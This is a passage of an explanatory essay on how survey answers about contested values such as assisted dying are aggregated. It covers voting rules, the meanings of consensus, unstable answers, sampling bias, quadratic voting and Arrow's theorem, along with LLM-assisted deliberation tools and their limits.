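# Turning survey answers into a collective view on contested values: voting rules, deliberation and AI

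## What it means to find a collective view in survey answers

Governments, companies and researchers often want to know what a group of people thinks about a question that divides it, such as whether the law should allow assisted dying or which patients should get scarce organs. They ask individuals and combine the answers into one result, which they may then present as public opinion, a consensus or the will of the people. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting systems. They worked with votes, but researchers now also apply AI systems to answers that people write in their own words.

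Such answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want or value, as opposed to what their behaviour shows. A person may tell an interviewer that everyone ought to donate organs and never register as a donor. A value is contested when people who agree on the facts still disagree about how much it should count. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kidney allocation in the United States. In the early 2000s, the rules for allocating donor kidneys took account of a patient's time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant could be expected to add. Critics objected that this was unfair to older patients and neglected medical urgency. Measurement could not determine how many years of waiting should outweigh a year of life. Experts, patients and advocates debated the rules in public consultations.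 The process took 20 years and produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables.

An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns many people's answers into one collective result. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, gives majority rule as the best-known example; other rules require two thirds of the votes or copy the vote of one person, the dictator. Three people voting yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes, and a rule has to return yes, no or a tie for each, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Most are absurd, but several are reasonable, and List concludes that no single rule is best everywhere, so whoever combines the answers has to choose a rule and defend that choice.

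It also matters whether survey answers record values, beliefs or preferences. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) distinguish people's values from their beliefs about what a policy will do, and both from the policy preference that follows from the two. Their example is a disputed road through rainforest in northern Australia. One group cares most about access for the local community and believes the road provides it, so they want it kept open. A survey that records only "keep it open" leaves out this reasoning, so it can't show what would change their minds. Evidence that the road does little for local access would matter a great deal to this group, but not to someone who likes the road for other reasons. Research on AI often skips the distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined papers that set out to align AI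 systems with human values and found that 79% did not define "values" and 82% used preferences as a stand-in.

### Factual questions and value questions

Much of the faith in combining many answers comes from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's working papers to correct some errors in the published figures. The dressed ox weighed 1,197 pounds, which was also the mean of the 787 legible guesses. The median, or middle guess, was 1,208 pounds. About half the entrants missed by 35 pounds or more.

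In the usual explanation, each guess is the true weight plus an error, *gᵢ = w + eᵢ*, so the mean guess is *w* plus the mean error. In the simplest version of the argument, given in *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the errors scatter evenly on both sides of the truth and so cancel. Condorcet's jury theorem is the counterpart for yes-or-no questions. If each juror has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and this rises towards 100% as the jury grows.

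Even for questions of fact, independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people share evidence, language and habits of thought, which push their errors in the same direction. If everyone at Plymouth had judged the ox from a photograph that made it look 100 pounds heavier, showing the photograph to ten thousand more people would not have corrected the error.

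A value question may have no *w* at all. When two people give different answers about assisted dying, they disagree, and averaging does not cancel a disagreement the way it cancels an error. Suppose ten people answer on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Ten 3s have a mean of 3, but so do five 1s and five 5s, even though nobody in that group holds the middle view. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises this worry about AI systems, where a single moderate answer can hide clusters of people whose judgments rest on incompatible values.

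The numbers on such a scale are also arbitrary. If three people rate proposal A at 3, 3 and 3, and proposal B at 1, 1 and 5, A wins on the mean, 3 to 2.33. If the top of the scale is relabelled 10 instead of 5, B wins, 4 to 3, although nobody's opinion has changed. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) points out that averages are meaningful only when the scale is not arbitrary. The median needs only an order from low to high, and here it favours A under both labellings. It also has a clear meaning when there is no correct answer to find. With an odd number of people, it is the one value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. The median was a good estimate in the case of the ox, but for a tax rate it describes where opinion balances.

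Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers. If so, the jury theorem could apply in principle, but it would be hard to know whether adding people made the majority more likely to be right or wrong. If each person is more often wrong than right, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the group grows. Nobody can measure the correct moral answer afterwards to check how accurate people were. Many disputes also contain factual questions, such as whether a law on assisted dying leads to pressure on old people, and a crowd (or better, a study) may help answer those. Combining answers to the value questions needs some other justification, such as fairness to the people who answered.

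### Four meanings of consensus

A reported "consensus" can be any of four things. Unanimity means everyone agrees. A majority view is one that more than half of respondents hold. Cross-group agreement means most members of each of several groups that usually disagree support the same position. An accepted text is a statement that group members endorse as a fair common position, even if it is not everyone's first choice.

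An invented example shows the difference between holding a view and accepting it as the group's. Ten people, six secular and four religious, consider four statements about the end of life. They say whether each statement is their own view, and then whether they would accept it as a fair statement of the group's common position on assisted dying.

| Statement | Own view: secular (of 6) | Own view: religious (of 4) | Own view: all (of 10) | Acceptable as common position (of 10) |
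|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patients should get effective pain relief. | 6 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Any terminally ill adult who asks for help to die should get it. | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| No doctor should have to help a patient die. | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The law should allow help to die only in the last six months of life, with two doctors' approval. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Everyone agrees with the statement on pain relief, but few would accept it as the group's position because it avoids the disputed question. A majority supports the broad right to die, but no religious members do. Most members of both groups, though not all, support the exemption for doctors. The narrow law matches nobody's own view, since the secular members want a broader law and the religious members want none, but nine of the ten could accept it.

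If every respondent belongs to exactly one group, any position with cross-group agreement also has a majority, but a majority doesn't guarantee cross-group agreement. Whether a position has a majority depends on whom the organiser recruits. If the organiser had recruited four secular and six religious people, with opinion within each group unchanged, support for the broad right to die would have dropped from six in ten to four in ten, and it would have lost its majority. Cross-group agreement depends on how the organiser divides the respondents, so a claim that a position "bridges divides" applies only to the divide chosen. If the original ten were divided by age into two groups of five, each with three secular members, the broad right to die would have three supporters in each group and would count as cross-group agreement.

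In practice, researchers use "consensus" just as loosely. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 studies that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In 232 of them, consensus meant that a set percentage of the panel agreed, usually 70%, 75% or 80%. A study protocol, *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, puts the usual range of cut-offs at 51% to 100%.

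Diplomats and standards bodies tend to use "consensus" to mean an accepted text. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, consensus in the General Assembly means that member states have negotiated the wording until all of them agree to adopt it without a vote. Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of technical terms, gives the definition used by the standards organisations ISO and IEC, which is general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. Such agreement need not be unanimous. Under that definition, whether there is consensus on the narrow law in the table depends on the tenth person. There is consensus if that person doesn't keep objecting, but not if they speak for a large church and sustain the objection, whatever percentage of people support the law.

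People can also accept one text for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which followers of different religious and moral doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer doubt that such agreement extends very far. They note that in a well-known example, religious toleration, the supporters are all liberals of one kind or another. Drawing on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, they add that each line of reasoning leads to a slightly different version of toleration, and that the differences appear when someone has to use the principle to settle a dispute.

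### From question to result

A health ministry that wanted the public's view on assisted dying would have to decide whether to ask all adults or patients and doctors in particular. It would also have to word the question, and a change of wording can change the answers. Finally, it would have to choose whether people answer by ticking boxes, ranking several options or writing free text. Each format limits what anyone can do with the answers later. For example, if supporters only tick a box, the ministry cannot tell whether they would also accept a narrower law.

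The ministry might let people read and talk before they answer. Discussion can change minds, but List finds that it rarely produces unanimity. Realistically, people would talk and then vote, so the ministry would still need an aggregation rule. Finally, someone has to put the result into words. From the table above, a press officer could truthfully write that six in ten people support a right to help in dying, that secular and religious people agree on protecting doctors, or that nine in ten would accept a narrow law. Each statement on its own would give readers a very different idea of what the ten people think.

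### What a language model adds

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next. With further training or suitable instructions, it can also summarise, write and answer questions. It adds three abilities for finding a collective view.

An LLM can take in whole paragraphs of argument. Tessler and colleagues note that online platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh handle large crowds by having participants vote on one another's short statements, and that these tools make little use of the reasons people give. An LLM can also write new options. In an ordinary poll, somebody has to think of a compromise before anyone can vote for it, whereas an LLM can draft dozens from what participants have written. It can also estimate, from a person's own paragraph, how that person would rank drafts they have never seen. Without these estimates,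 ten people judging 32 drafts each would have to make 320 judgments, which few volunteers would put up with. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts statements, predicts each participant's ranking of them and picks a winner with a conventional voting rule.

These abilities create new risks. The model may attribute opinions to the group that nobody expressed, and a reader cannot easily check one paragraph against a thousand contributions. Its predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence without anyone having decided this. LLMs also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same answers can produce a different summary on a second run. An aggregation rule returns the same result for the same answers, so an LLM that simply writes up "what the group thinks" is not, strictly speaking, following one. A separate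 voting step makes part of the process fixed and open to inspection, but the model still produces the drafts and the predicted votes.

### Five tests of a reliable result

Whether a person or a machine combined the answers, the result can be reliable in five separate ways: the answers measure something stable, a rerun gives the same result, the people asked represent the population, a few actors cannot steer the result, and it does not erase minorities.

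Stability concerns the individual. If someone supports assisted dying but opposes it two weeks later without having learned anything new, or switches when the interviewer rephrases the question, they did not have much of a view to collect. Researchers can test for this by asking the same people again and by varying the wording.

A rerun repeats the whole procedure with fresh respondents, or runs the software again on the old answers. Small groups give less consistent results when the respondents change. If 60% of a population supports a proposal, a random sample of ten will have a majority in favor only about 63% of the time, while a random sample of a thousand will almost always have one.

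Results can be repeatable even when the sample is unrepresentative. An organiser who always recruits through the same website will get much the same answer each time, but will also keep missing the same people. The 2,110 British participants whose answers trained the Habermas Machine came from a crowd-sourcing platform, and Tessler and colleagues report that people over 65 were underrepresented, which is a serious gap on a question such as assisted dying.

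How much people can steer the result by misreporting their views depends heavily on the aggregation rule. Suppose five people say what percentage of a health budget should go to care for the dying, and their honest answers are 5, 10, 10, 15 and 20. The mean is 12. If the last person claims to want 60, the mean rises to 20, which is what that person actually wanted. The median is 10 in both cases. Dietrich and List prove that nobody can pull the median towards their own view by misreporting it. But when a survey covers several linked questions, the medians for each question may contradict one another. Where the answers to three or more questions constrain each other, Dietrich and List show that no rule can prevent manipulation and also accept every consistent set of answers, treat people equally, treat the competing positions equally and always return a consistent result.

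A majority count, an average or a summary of common ground can hide minority views. Dryzek and Niemeyer report the political theorist Iris Marion Young's complaint that appeals to unity and the common good tend to equate that good with the interests of the powerful, and ask the disadvantaged to set their own concerns aside. Protecting minorities can also conflict with preventing people from steering the result by exaggerating their answers. In the budget example, suppose the two people who want the most money now need far more, and honestly raise their answers to 30 and 40. The median is still 10. A rule that disregards exaggeration also disregards their greater need, because the answers look the same in both cases.

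## What a survey answer measures

An aggregation rule can only combine the answers people give, and several problems can affect those answers before anyone counts them. A person may answer the same question differently a month later, or if a different question comes before it. People who take part in a survey may differ from those who don't. A survey also records the same yes from someone who has worried about assisted dying for years and someone who wants the interview to end.

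### Unstable answers

The classic evidence comes from panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. In the late 1950s, American researchers asked the same voters the same policy questions roughly every two years. The political scientist Philip Converse analysed the results in 1964. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, and ten in twenty would have done so by tossing a coin. Answers from 1956 also predicted answers from 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers would have been better predictors.

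Converse concluded that some people had firm views on such questions and that the rest answered more or less at random. Thirteen people in twenty would be expected to repeat their answer if six had firm views and seven of the other fourteen repeated theirs by luck. Random answers pull a collective result towards an even split. If five of the six people with firm views support a policy, the poll will show about twelve supporters in twenty, or 60%, even though support among people with firm views is 83%. Repeated polls will also show roughly 60% each time, so a steady total doesn't prove that individual answers are steady.

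Converse's two-group model almost perfectly fitted answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, but fitted other questions less well. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a rival school, which holds that people have stable attitudes but vague questions make them hard to report, and finds neither account satisfactory. In its example, interviewers asked Americans in January and June 1980 whether the country should cooperate with Russia or get tougher. Only about half gave the same answer both times, but just 13% switched sides. Most of the movement was into or out of the middle and "unsure" categories.

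Zaller and Feldman's theory rests on three assumptions. Most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which the theory calls "considerations". When an interviewer asks a question, people answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but those they have thought about recently are more likely to.

Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of assisted dying and four against. If only one comes to mind, at random, they will say yes 60% of the time and give the same answer in two interviews only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If all ten came to mind, they would always say yes. Their answers vary because they answer quickly, even though their opinions haven't changed between interviews.

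A 1987 survey gave the theory some support. In May, one respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Before some respondents answered, interviewers asked them what the issue brought to mind. About three quarters of these people showed some sign of conflict, such as making remarks on both sides. Among people who explained their answers only afterwards, 36% to 48% did, depending on the issue. Classifying the remarks took judgment, and when two coders checked the same case, they disagreed 10% to 15% of the time.

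### Wording, order and the pull of "agree"

If people answer from whatever comes to mind, a questionnaire can change their answers by bringing something to mind. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment on whether the United States should admit communist reporters. Half the sample was first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. In that half, 73% then said the United States should admit communist reporters, compared with 37% in the other half. Presumably the earlier question made people think about fairness.

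Changing a single verb can also change people's answers. In an experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 54% of Americans who gave an opinion said that the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. In a comparable group, 75% said that it should not allow them. Forbidding something and not allowing it have the same legal effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Under majority rule, both wordings would lead to a ban, but if a ban required two thirds, only the "allow" wording would produce one.

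People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked a second group whether social conditions were more to blame than individuals, and 57% agreed. If the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. A pollster could have reported a majority for either view, depending on which statement they used.

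Zaller and Feldman cite research that found such effects among all kinds of respondents, so a pollster could not eliminate them by screening out uninformed people.

### Asking the same moral question again

Answers might be steadier on choices about who lives and who dies than on foreign policy, which is remote from most people's lives. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people were less likely to recognise them. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed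 in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Choices between them split 53% to 47%.

In the larger of the two studies, 52 participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on the three hard pairs and at most 1% of the time on the three easy ones. Only five were consistent on every repeated pair. Across both studies, the rate for controversial pairs was 10% to 18%, according to the abstract.

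These rates make people look more consistent than a simple retest would. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, but the answers from two of those sessions, chosen at random, would differ 36% of the time. Most surveys about moral questions ask only once, so researchers can't tell whether an answer is the person's usual one.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason. After each choice, a window asked participants to confirm it, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the pair described above, they spent 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Their answers were also less stable on close calls, where the two patients were nearly equal according to the priorities implied by participants' other choices.

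In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) report a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The rate for the general public may be higher, because only 404 of the 1,410 people who took part completed that many sessions, and those who kept coming back were probably more conscientious than those who left. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

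These rates are well below the roughly 50% in the Russia example, but the figures are only loosely comparable. Participants in the kidney studies chose between two options and answered again within days, while respondents to the political survey used a seven-point scale and answered again after five months.

Some changes of answer should carry more weight than others. Many of the steadier participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later answers, or they may have been tired, which would favor the earlier ones. We can't tell which from their choices alone. Asking people for their reasons can help, but it may also change their answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which two participants,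 when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter.

### Who answers

To take a random sample, the organiser draws people by lot, so everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. If a share *p* of the population supports a proposal and *n* people answer, the typical error from chance, or standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of samples give a share within two standard errors of *p*. If opinion is evenly divided and 1,000 people answer, two standard errors is about three percentage points.

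In a self-selected sample, people volunteer, for instance by following a link or joining a paid panel. Adding volunteers reduces random error but not the error that arises because volunteers differ from other people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India in 2021 with official records of how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The larger survey, a self-selected sample of typically 25,000 people, overstated the share by 37 percentage points on average. The other, a designed survey of 2,700 people, overstated it by 14. The larger survey's average error was about the same size as the standard error of a random sample of two people, which is 35 points when opinion is evenly divided.

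The study splits the error into three parts. In a population of *N* people, of whom *n* answer,

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

where *σ* measures how much answers vary across the population and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they take part. Random selection keeps *ρ* close to zero. Self-selection does not, and even a tiny correlation does great damage in a large population. With 100 million adults, 25,000 volunteers and an evenly divided public, a correlation of just 0.005 produces an error of 16 points.

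Weighting is the standard remedy when a survey reaches too few people from some groups. It counts their answers more heavily, so that each group has the same share of the result as it has of the population. For example, if a website asks 1,000 people about assisted dying and too few of them are older, each older person's answer counts for more.

| Age | Share of population | People in sample | Weight | Support in sample |
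|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 75% | 900 | 75/90 = 0.83 | 70% |
| 65 and over | 25% | 100 | 25/10 = 2.5 | 40% |

The raw result is 630 + 40 = 670 supporters, or 67%. The weighted result is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 = 62.5%. Because the weighted result relies heavily on 100 older people, it is as uncertain as one from an unweighted sample of 800. The larger problem is that weighting corrects the share of older people in the sample but not which older people chose to answer. Older people who answer surveys on websites may be less religious than others of their age. If support among all older people is really 20%, the true figure is 57.5%, and readers could not detect the error from the table.

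Pew Research Center (2023) tested how a panel's recruitment method affects the accuracy of its surveys. In 2021 it gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults in six samples, three from panels that recruit at random and three from opt-in panels, which people choose to join. It weighted each sample on twelve variables, including internet use and religion as well as the usual demographic ones, and compared the answers with government data on topics such as health, voting and work. Even after weighting, the average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the randomly recruited samples.

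The errors were largest for adults under 30 and Hispanic adults. NORC (2025), a research organisation that runs its own randomly recruited panel, cites a separate Pew evaluation of nine opt-in panels in which errors for some groups reached 15 points. Some of the error comes from people who click through a questionnaire without answering sincerely, and now also from bots. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* describes a December 2023 opt-in poll which suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* reports that a random sample a few months later found that very few did. Insincere answers distort estimates of rare views the most. If one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random, a view that nobody holds will appear to have 5% support,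 while a view that half the public holds will still show 50%.

Random selection has its own problems, mainly that many of the people selected refuse to take part. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random recruitment is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They have an interest in the question, since they work for a company that sells both kinds of survey, but they have a point, because refusal is also a form of self-selection. Published margins of error account for little of the error this causes. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with known COVID-19 vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points. In 29 of the 34, the error was too large to be explained by chance.

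All these tests used facts that someone could check. No official record shows what the public thinks about assisted dying, so a biased sample on that question can go undetected indefinitely.

### How much people care

Suppose 60 people mildly favour closing a road and 40 people, who need it to get to work, are desperate to keep it open. A yes-or-no question would show 60% in favour, but not how strongly people feel. The usual remedy is a Likert scale, a row of options running from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour". Averaging the ratings assumes that the arbitrary numbers assigned to these options measure real distances between opinions, and that "strongly" means the same to everyone. Respondents also give up nothing by choosing a strong answer, so they can strongly favour every proposal in a survey, and partisans may give strong answers out of loyalty to their party.

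In quadratic voting, each additional vote on a proposal costs more than the last. Each respondent gets a budget, often 100 credits, to spend on votes for or against a list of proposals, and *n* votes on one proposal cost *n*² credits. The first vote costs one credit, the second three and the third five. Suppose someone cares about gun control and the minimum wage in the ratio 4 to 3, and wants to maximise 4*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are the votes on each. With *a*² + *b*² = 100, the best choice is eight votes on gun control and six on the minimum wage, which cost 64 and 36 credits and match the ratio. If every vote cost one credit, the same person would do best to put all 100 votes on gun control, and the answers would show only which issue mattered more to them. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) reports that the method needs both the fixed budget and the quadratic price to work.

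In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) compared quadratic voting with a Likert scale in a survey on ten American policy proposals that about 3,200 people completed. People using quadratic voting took about 30 seconds longer and revised their answers five times on average, compared with once on the Likert scale. Their answers clustered less at the extremes. They liked the survey slightly less, rating it 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5, and some complained that the limited budget of credits kept them from saying what they felt. They also gave oddly few proposals zero votes. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some people spent leftover credits on proposals about which they had no opinion, so the method may record some opinions that people don't hold.

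A good measure of intensity should predict what people will do about an issue. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to a Likert scale, a Likert scale plus a question about personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents could then donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning on guns or immigration. Some could later write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. Quadratic votes predicted donations better than Likert answers did, and in the later tasks their link with behaviour was at least twice as strong. The importance question helped less consistently, although in the later, smaller round its performance could not be distinguished from that of quadratic voting. More people abandoned the quadratic survey (6% against 1%).

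Nearly everyone strongly agreed with equal pay for women on the Likert scale, so it was hard to tell from their answers who cared most about it. Quadratic voting let people show how much they cared by casting more votes, and the more votes people cast on equal pay, the more likely they were to be women.

The method still cannot compare one person's feelings with another's. Everyone gets 100 credits, whether they care strongly about all ten issues or about none. Six votes on an issue show that it ranks high among that person's concerns on this list. If the organiser adds another issue the person cares about, they may cast only four votes on the first, even though they feel as strongly about it as before. Equal budgets may share influence fairly, but they don't measure who would suffer most from losing.

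A finer measure does not necessarily change the decision. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, Casella and Sanchez (2019) had 313 Californians use a simplified quadratic scheme on four proposed ballot measures, and all four outcomes matched those of an ordinary majority vote. They also simulated 10,000 elections by redrawing voters from their sample. A minority won at least one measure in 30% of the simulations, averaged across several assumptions about how people use their votes. The result lowered total welfare in 31% of those cases. They estimated welfare by asking people to divide 100 points among the measures by importance.

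*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* (Bassetti, Chen and Dias) describes an undated pilot in Brisbane in which councillors received the results of either a quadratic or a Likert survey of residents. Councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely with either survey. With only about 25 councillors, the pilot could have missed a modest difference.

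### What careful design can fix

Some of these faults are easy to reduce. A designer can replace "agree or disagree" with a choice between two opposed statements, so people can't simply agree with whatever they are shown. The designer can also repeat a few questions a week later and publish the share of answers that changed alongside the result. Asking people for their reasons before they answer brings more considerations to mind. Selecting people at random and following up with those who don't reply costs more, but it improves accuracy more than adding thousands of volunteers does.

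Other remedies hide a problem without solving it. Many pollsters randomize the order of questions so that no single order distorts the total. In the experiment on communist reporters, this would have produced support of about 55%, halfway between 37% and 73%. That majority would have come from combining two question orders that drew very different answers. Zaller and Feldman regard such measures as patches on the mistaken idea that each person has one fixed attitude for the survey to find. Publishing both figures would be more informative, since the gap shows how much opinion depends on whether people have fairness in mind.

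An ambivalent person may not have a single answer that better questions could uncover, though discussion might help them reach one. A survey can collect evidence about how strongly people feel, but its designer has to decide how much a strong feeling should count relative to a mild one. Giving everyone one vote, or 100 credits, is a judgment about fairness that the designer makes before anyone answers.

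## Voting rules and the limits proved about them

Even if a survey has none of these faults, the collective result can depend on the rule used to combine the answers. Suppose 100 people rank three options for the law on assisted dying. Option A allows it for any terminally ill adult, B allows it only in the last six months of life, and C bans it.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
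|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A (broad) | B (narrow) | C (ban) |
| 35 | C (ban) | B (narrow) | A (broad) |
| 15 | B (narrow) | A (broad) | C (ban) |
| 10 | B (narrow) | C (ban) | A (broad) |

Plurality voting counts only first choices, so A wins with 40 votes to 35 for C and 25 for B.

Instant runoff, often called ranked-choice voting, repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes each of its votes to that voter's next choice, until one option has a majority. Suppose A has 40 first choices, C has 35 and B has 25. The rule eliminates B, 15 of its votes pass to A and 10 to C, and A wins by 55 to 45.

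The Borda count gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. A gets 40 × 2 + 15 = 95 points, B gets 25 × 2 + 75 = 125 and C gets 35 × 2 + 10 = 80, so B wins.

Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

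B loses under plurality and instant runoff because few people rank it first, and neither rule takes account of the 75 people who rank it second. An organiser who used plurality could truthfully report that the broad right was the most popular choice, although 60 of the 100 people would rather have the narrow law. The Condorcet winner has a good claim to be the collective view, since a majority would object to replacing it with any other option on the list. But few people may be enthusiastic about it.

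The rules often agree in practice. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) covers 191 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. Instant runoff and plurality produced different winners in 18 of them. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) applied several rules to rankings from many sources, including Formula 1 races. Where a Condorcet winner existed, instant runoff chose it 94% of the time, and plurality and Borda each chose it 88% of the time. In a set of city rankings, however, instant runoff chose it only 60% of the time and plurality 46%.

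Plurality can fail badly when few voters rank a popular compromise first. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys to work out how voters in 253 national elections ranked the parties or candidates. The Dutch party D66 would have beaten every other party head to head in 2010, 2017 and 2021, but it received 7%, 12% and 15% of the vote. The survey for Mexico's 2000 presidential election suggests that the winner would have lost to each of his main rivals in a two-way contest.

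### Majorities that go in circles

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose 35 people rank the options A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and the other 32 rank them C, A, B. The last group wants a ban but prefers a broad right to a narrow one, perhaps because its members find a six-month limit arbitrary.

Now 67 people prefer A to B, 68 prefer B to C and 65 prefer C to A. Whichever option the organiser picks, about two thirds of the group prefer another. Each person's ranking is coherent, but the majority preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

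In a cycle, the order of voting can decide the outcome. Suppose a committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with A against B, the final winner is C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A. If it starts with A against C, the final winner is B. In each case the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner.

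### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty was not peculiar to majority voting. He listed conditions that a good rule for combining rankings should meet, and showed that no rule could meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents them in what is now the standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
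- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

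Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails whenever majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow's theorem is that every rule fails at least one of the five conditions when there are three or more options.

One way to prove Arrow's theorem is to assume that a rule meets the other four conditions and show that it must have a dictator. Call a group "decisive" if the collective ranking follows it on every pair of options whenever its members agree. The weak Pareto condition makes the group of all voters decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

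Split a decisive group into two halves. Let one half rank the options A, B, C and the other half B, C, A, while everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. These are the same three rankings that produced the cycle. Both halves prefer B to C, so the collective ranking must put B above C. There are then two possibilities for A and C:

- The collective ranking puts A above C. Only the A, B, C half wants this, so that half has prevailed against everyone else.
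- The collective ranking puts C level with A or above it. Since B is above C, B must also be above A. Only the B, C, A half wants this, so that half has prevailed against everyone else.

Either way, half of the group gets its way on one pair of options against everyone else. It must then get its way on every pair. Suppose a group can put A above B against everyone else's wishes. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The collective ranking then has A above B because the group prevails, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must have A above C. We assumed nothing about how the people outside the group rank A against C, so by independence the group gets its way on A and C whatever they think. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

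The smaller group is therefore decisive too. Repeating the split leads eventually to a decisive group with one member, who is a dictator.

The proof of Arrow's theorem uses Condorcet's three rankings, and *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes recent work showing that the theorem formally generalises his paradox. The theorem rules out a method that succeeds for every possible set of rankings, but it doesn't show how often a given method fails on the rankings people actually have. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he concluded from it that "the will of the people" was an incoherent idea.

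### What each way out costs

Cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of people is also odd, pairwise majority voting always produces a ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median person, who has as many people's favourites on one side as on the other.

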